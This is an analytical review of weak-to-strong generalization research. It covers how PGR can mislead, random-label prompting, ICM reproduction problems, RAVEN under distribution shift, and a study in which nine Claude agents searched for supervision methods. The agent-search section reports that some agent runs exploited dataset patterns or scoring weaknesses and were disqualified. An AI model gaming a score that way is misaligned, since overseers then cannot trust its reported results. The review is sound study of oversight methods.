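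Direct on-policy distillation also depends on ground truth, though less obviously. A program with access to the right answers rewarded the small model during training, and the difference between the model's copies from before and after training carries that information to the student. The method could also transfer the effect of training on human preferences, and Feng and colleagues cite earlier work that does something similar. Subtracting the earlier copy would remove the small model's original weaknesses, but not errors in the reward. If raters had favoured confident answers over accurate ones, the small model would have become more confident, and so would the student.

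## Whether the gains hold for new data, larger models and human supervisors

In almost all of these experiments, the researchers had the correct answers and used a small model in place of a human supervisor. Either condition could make a method look better than it would in real use, and so could the way researchers measure the gains.

### What the performance gap recovered can hide

The performance gap recovered (PGR) becomes erratic when the supervisor and the ceiling have similar scores. When Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the supervisor solved 116 problems per thousand, the student 92 and the ceiling 126. Guo and Yang report a PGR of about −2.4, because the student fell 24 problems short of a supervisor that was itself only 10 below the ceiling. With their filter, the student solved 13 more problems per thousand, and its PGR rose by almost 1.4.

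One unstable ratio like this can distort an average over many tasks. If nine tasks have a PGR of 0.5 and a tenth has −2.4, the mean is 0.21, although the median is still 0.5.

Percentage improvements in PGR can also make small gains sound large. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method improved average PGR on three image tasks by 55 percent over an ordinary ensemble. PGR rose from 0.10 to 0.16, and accuracy rose from 49.7 to 51.5 percent.

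The measured gain also depends on the starting point. PGR can count accuracy that a student had before training as a gain, as one of the *Trust Functions* experiments showed. Goel and colleagues instead measure each student's gain from its own initial accuracy. Their students gained 7.4 points on average but ended only 3.3 points above their supervisors, so comparing them with their supervisors understates how much the training helped.

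### Gains from prompts with random labels

A few examples in the prompt can greatly improve a pretrained model's answers, even if the examples have random labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. They used the datasets on which Wen, Ankner and colleagues had tested internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method that searches for labels a model can predict from one another.

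Researchers put examples in the prompt and randomly labelled half of them true and half false. Depending on the dataset, this closed 53 to 93 percent of the performance gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. On Alpaca, the human-preference dataset, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within one point of prompts with correct labels. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off at about 61 percent with random labels and reached about 68 percent with correct ones.

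Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so the examples must have helped by showing the model the kind of task and the form of answer expected. Weak labels may help partly in the same way. Tao and Li's results on preferences fit this explanation, since their student achieved about two-thirds of the usual improvement when trained on labels that contradicted the human choices. To show that weak labels convey more than the task format, researchers would have to compare them with random ones.

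Shrivastava and colleagues also tried feeding the model's own predictions back to it as examples and removing contradictions between them. With training sets of only about 2,000 items, fine-tuning on the resulting labels recovered 91 to 99 percent of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on correct labels. With about 30,000 items, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points, while the unsupervised methods improved less, stayed level or fell to between 50 and 55 percent. The researchers think this is because longer training on correct labels gives a model new abilities as well as bringing out those it already has.

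A PGR near 1 may reflect a low ceiling. If a supervisor scores 60 percent, a student scores 77 percent, and a ceiling model trained on 2,000 correct labels scores 78 percent, the PGR is 0.94. If training on 30,000 correct labels raised the ceiling to 88 percent, the same student's PGR would be 0.61.

When they tried to reproduce ICM with the published code and original settings, the accuracy of its labels for Alpaca rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before it had labelled all 256 examples. They also found that ICM's consistency rule for TruthfulQA, the dataset of common misconceptions, relied on the correct labels. For instance, the rule forced ICM to give two false answers to the same question the same label. ICM could then label several harder answers correctly by recognising one obvious falsehood, which may have inflated its score on that dataset.

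### Choosing methods with the answers in hand

Researchers who compare methods by scoring them against ground truth use information that a real supervisor would lack. Burns and colleagues checked their students against ground truth many times while developing their methods, though they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of this process. EleutherAI used only weak labels to decide when to stop training and still found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where the models' scores left room for one. So the basic effect doesn't depend on using ground truth to pick the best stopping point, but the size of the gains from a new method might.

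Suppose researchers try 100 methods that all have a true PGR of 0.2, and that chance moves each measured score by about 0.1 in either direction. The best of the 100 will typically score about 0.45, but on a fresh test the same method would score about 0.2.

Failures are also harder to notice without ground truth. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody could test such a detector on the cases it is meant to catch, so developers might not find out that it doesn't work until it fails catastrophically.

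### A search by nine AI agents

The largest reported gain on preferences comes from a search that relied heavily on such scores. In the study that Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B to supervise Qwen3-4B on comparisons between chat responses. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods:

- direct training
- training on confident labels only
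- unsupervised elicitation
- training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor

The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then took over, each in its own sandbox. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared findings and code. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. They removed the correct labels from the sandboxes, but the agents could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR. After five more days, or 800 hours of combined agent time, they had reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without separate directions soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human researchers' PGR.

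One of the methods they discovered, which had a PGR of 0.93, begins with contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS looks for a direction in a model's activations along which contradictory answers get opposite scores.

1. The method shows the student each pair of responses in both orders and trains a CCS probe on the activations. The weak labels settle which end of the probe's scale means "better".
2. It samples the training data so that items on which the probe and the weak label agree appear often, especially if either is confident. Items on which they disagree rarely appear.
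3. The student trains on this sample once, using the supervisor's probabilities as labels.
4. The method then makes small random changes to the student's parameters and moves them in the directions that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the two responses swap places. This step uses no labels.
5. It repeats the whole process 16 times from different random starting points and combines the students' answers.

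The score in step 4 multiplies consistency by confidence. Suppose a student gives response A a 90 percent chance of being better whether A comes first or second. Its consistency is 1 and its confidence is 0.8, so it scores 0.8. A student that gives 90 percent to whichever response comes first has the same confidence but a consistency of 0.2, so it scores 0.16. The score therefore penalises a preference for position, but a student that always prefers the longer response could score as well as one that judges quality.

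Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the weak label as evidence to weigh against the student's own prediction. It first queries the untrained student about each pair, using several prompts and showing the pair in both orders. From the student's answers and the supervisor's confidence, it estimates how often the supervisor would choose A if A were better, and how often if B were. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the student's prediction with the weak label. The student trains on the resulting probabilities, and the method uses the trained student's predictions to revise its estimates twice.

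Suppose the untrained student gives A an 80 percent chance of being better, or odds of 4 to 1, but the supervisor chooses B. If, on similar pairs, the supervisor chooses B 30 percent of the time when A is better and 60 percent of the time when B is better, its choice halves the odds to 2 to 1, and the new label gives A a probability of 67 percent. If the supervisor chose B equally often in both cases, its choice would provide no information, and the label would stay at 80 percent.

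Both methods draw much of their information from the student. In the first, the weak labels orient the probe and guide one pass of training, but the later improvement comes from the student's consistency with itself. In the second, the weak labels only shift the student's existing predictions. The high PGRs are therefore good evidence that the student already contained a lot of information about people's preferences, but much weaker evidence that the supervisor's labels conveyed it.

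Simpler methods also did well. Training first on the half of the labels the supervisor was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate, reached 0.68. However, the agents could try so many variations that the researchers describe the test set as essentially a validation set, one used to choose between methods. Some runs also exploited patterns in the datasets or weaknesses in the scoring, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

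### From small models to Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers tested two discovered methods on two other tasks, changing only the methods' settings, and got mixed results. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about twice the best human-tuned result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

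The training comparisons for the chat task came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test also included comparisons from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which gave some protection against overfitting to one dataset. But the agents received scores that covered all of these, so even the unfamiliar data could influence which method they chose.

The researchers then tried the method based on Bayes' rule on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and comparisons of how helpful responses were. The best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Sonnet's pretrained version favored one response over the other too slightly to correct many weak labels. The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they had it answer with a single token, "A" or "B". Letting it reason first might have produced clearer answers, but they didn't test this.

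Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe the method in this trial as the agents' most effective. But the fuller research post identifies it as the Bayesian method, whose PGR on the original task was 0.78. The failed trial is therefore a warning about methods that depend on a model's initial predictions. It doesn't show whether the method that reached 0.97 would work on a larger model.

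Negative results may not carry over either. The researchers note that methods involving reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on these small models but might work on more capable ones. Anyone who tested only small models would discard these methods.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes later work in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce one known fault at a time, such as deception or flattery. Benchmarks chosen in advance determined whether a fix worked. Anthropic acknowledges that the accepted fixes may have harmed abilities it didn't measure, and that it didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. These agents also had a score to improve, but for questions that people can't judge reliably, finding a trustworthy score is a large part of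 the problem.

### When supervisors label unfamiliar data

In the standard design, the supervisor learns from the same kind of data it later labels, but people often have to judge things outside their experience. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who is used to one machine and misreads scans from another.

They imitated this by training supervisors on one dataset and having them label another. In their first test, an image classifier trained on ordinary photographs labelled photographs corrupted in 19 different ways. For 11 of the 19, direct training made the student worse than its supervisor.

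Results held up better on text. In the table, "familiar" means the supervisor was trained on the same kind of data it labelled. For Amazon reviews, the new data came from reviewers the supervisor hadn't seen. For preferences, the supervisor was trained on comparisons about helpfulness and then labelled comparisons about harmlessness. The review scores are accuracies, and the preference scores are the percentage of responses that won when GPT-4o judged them. PGR is in brackets. RAVEN is Jeon and colleagues' own method.

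| Task and models | Data | Supervisor | Direct training | RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Llama 1B → 8B | Familiar | 69.7 | 70.2 (0.31) | 70.4 (0.44) | 71.3 |
| Reviews, Llama 1B → 8B | New | 68.2 | 68.6 (0.11) | 71.1 (0.75) | 72.2 |
| Reviews, Qwen 0.5B → 7B | Familiar | 67.7 | 68.6 (0.53) | 68.9 (0.72) | 69.4 |
| Reviews, Qwen 0.5B → 7B | New | 66.3 | 67.7 (0.30) | 70.2 (0.86) | 70.8 |
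| Preferences, Qwen 0.5B → 7B | Familiar | 59.8 | 61.5 (0.23) | 63.6 (0.53) | 67.0 |
| Preferences, Qwen 0.5B → 7B | New | 59.8 | 61.4 (0.22) | 64.0 (0.59) | 67.0 |

On reviews, direct training recovered a much smaller share of the gap when the reviewers were new. The true drop may be larger, because the students had more training items in the tests with new data. On preferences, the share barely changed, but the students in the test with new data had three times as many training items, which could have offset a drop.

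On reviews by new reviewers, the confidence loss, which adds the student's own confident answers to the training target, did worse than direct training for all three pairs of models that Jeon and colleagues tested. Its PGR was almost zero for the Llama pair in the table.

RAVEN uses several supervisors, because some cope with new data better than others. Its main version works as follows.

1. The researchers train three weak models that differ only in their random starting points, and all three label the new data.
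2. The student trains first on items where all three agree, with equal weight on each supervisor.
3. It then trains on all the items. At each step, the method adjusts both the student and the weight on each supervisor so that the student's answers and the weighted labels fit each other better.

The second step is meant to stop the student from favouring whichever supervisor matches its first, poorly trained guesses. In the image experiments, where the researchers examined the weights, the most accurate supervisor usually received the largest weight, even though the method used no correct labels.

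This probably works because the student's pretrained features make accurate labels easier to fit than erratic ones. But consistent mistakes may also be easy to fit, so the student could favour labellers who share its mistakes, as with co-supervised learning. Jeon and colleagues say it is unclear whether models that differ only in their random starting points can represent the diversity of human annotators. When they also varied the supervisors' architectures and training data, RAVEN still did better than the alternatives, but only on images.

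The data can also change after the student is trained. Le and colleagues found gains on harmlessness comparisons, but these shrank on another harmlessness dataset, even though the supervisor had labelled familiar data. A method would need to handle both kinds of change, since people will supervise models on unfamiliar tasks and then use them on different ones.

### How people differ from small supervisors

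Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their experiments may be easier than learning from human supervisors. The first, which they call imitation saliency, is that future models may copy people's mistakes more easily than today's student models copy the mistakes of a small supervisor model.

The test that puts the weak label in the prompt shows how much copying can hurt performance, but not how easily a model would copy a human supervisor.

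One response is to avoid human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe unsupervised elicitation as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervision. This removes the errors of particular labellers, but the student has still learned from what people write, so errors common in human writing remain. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that simple unsupervised techniques may fail where people's beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong.

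Burns and colleagues call the other difference pretraining leakage. Their student models were probably pretrained on human answers to similar questions, whereas a model that surpasses people may have gained knowledge that nobody has written down, for example through reinforcement learning.

Their main reply is their image experiment, in which the student outperformed AlexNet without having seen category labels in pretraining. Jeon and colleagues used the same kinds of models and found that the supervisor scored 54.9 percent, the student 66.8 and the ceiling 74.5, a PGR of about 0.61. A student can therefore recover much of the gap without having seen the answers in pretraining. Photographs may be a favourable case, though, because cats and lorries look different even without labels, whereas a persuasive bad answer can look much like a good one.

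Later evidence on language is harder to interpret. PGRs were low on Wen, Qiu and colleagues' mathematics and code tests and on the artificial command language SCAN, as would be expected if leakage had inflated earlier results. But Wen, Qiu and colleagues' student was far smaller than GPT-4, and the supervisors on SCAN were wrong about most items, so leakage may not be the only cause.

New test data don't rule out leakage either. Wen, Ankner and colleagues point out that the comparisons they used to train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet were certainly not in its pretraining data, so the model could not have memorised the answers. But it had still read a great deal of human writing about what is helpful, harmless or honest, which counts as leakage in the broader sense.

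### Studies with people as supervisors

The most direct check would be to repeat the experiment with people as the weak supervisors. No study seems to have done this with the full design, in which people label the training data, a student model learns from their labels and a ceiling model learns from better ones. The closest work compares human labels with labels a model produced for itself.

One such comparison, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, used the task of guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. The five annotators were right 60 percent of the time on the test items, but only 53.8 percent of the time on the 48 items used as examples in the model's prompt. The model did worse with these human labels than with ICM's.

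This is a very weak test of human supervision, because the people were barely better than guessing on the items that mattered and there were only 48 examples. Labels also improved the model's score very little. When Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the task, it scored about 75 percent with no examples and about 78 percent with many correctly labelled ones. With the people's 60 percent as the baseline, the model would have had a PGR of about 0.83 without any labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues had reported only about 65 percent without examples. Shrivastava and colleagues aren't sure why the figures differ, but they found a stray space at the end of the original prompts that may have lowered scores.

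The Alpaca preference task is closer to what developers use human labels for, and ICM's labels did slightly better on it than human ones. Its test set also uses majority votes, which are a better reference than one person's label. But the comparison has no ceiling model trained on majority votes, so it can't show how much of the gap the student recovered. Majority votes would also reflect any habit that most labellers share.

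Anthropic's production labels provide a stronger human baseline. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an early account by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reports that an assistant built on Claude Haiku 3.5 without human labels outperformed one trained with them. But in the later experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet, the two assistants performed equally well on average. The one trained with human labels did better on mathematics and code, and the researchers suspect this is because people label such clear-cut tasks more accurately.

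The Sonnet experiment also helps answer whether a reward model trained without reliable labels still works once an assistant optimizes against it, a question Burns and colleagues left open. Both assistants trained for 250,000 episodes, and the one whose reward model was trained without human labels learned faster. Another Anthropic reward model did the scoring, so the result can't rule out faults that the two reward models share.

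Among these studies of human labels, only the study by Bai and colleagues checked a model against a second group of people. The model did slightly better than its crowdworkers, but that could have come from averaging out random errors.

Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade pupils supervise the strongest available models, to see whether the results resemble those from small supervisor models. They also mention "sandwiching", an experimental design that uses both weak and strong human judges. For preferences, the weaker group could label responses quickly while experts with more time judged a separate set. The original labellers could then see the experts' reasons and say whether they would change their choices. Researchers would then have a reference other than the labellers' original choices for testing whether a student had learned what the labellers meant.
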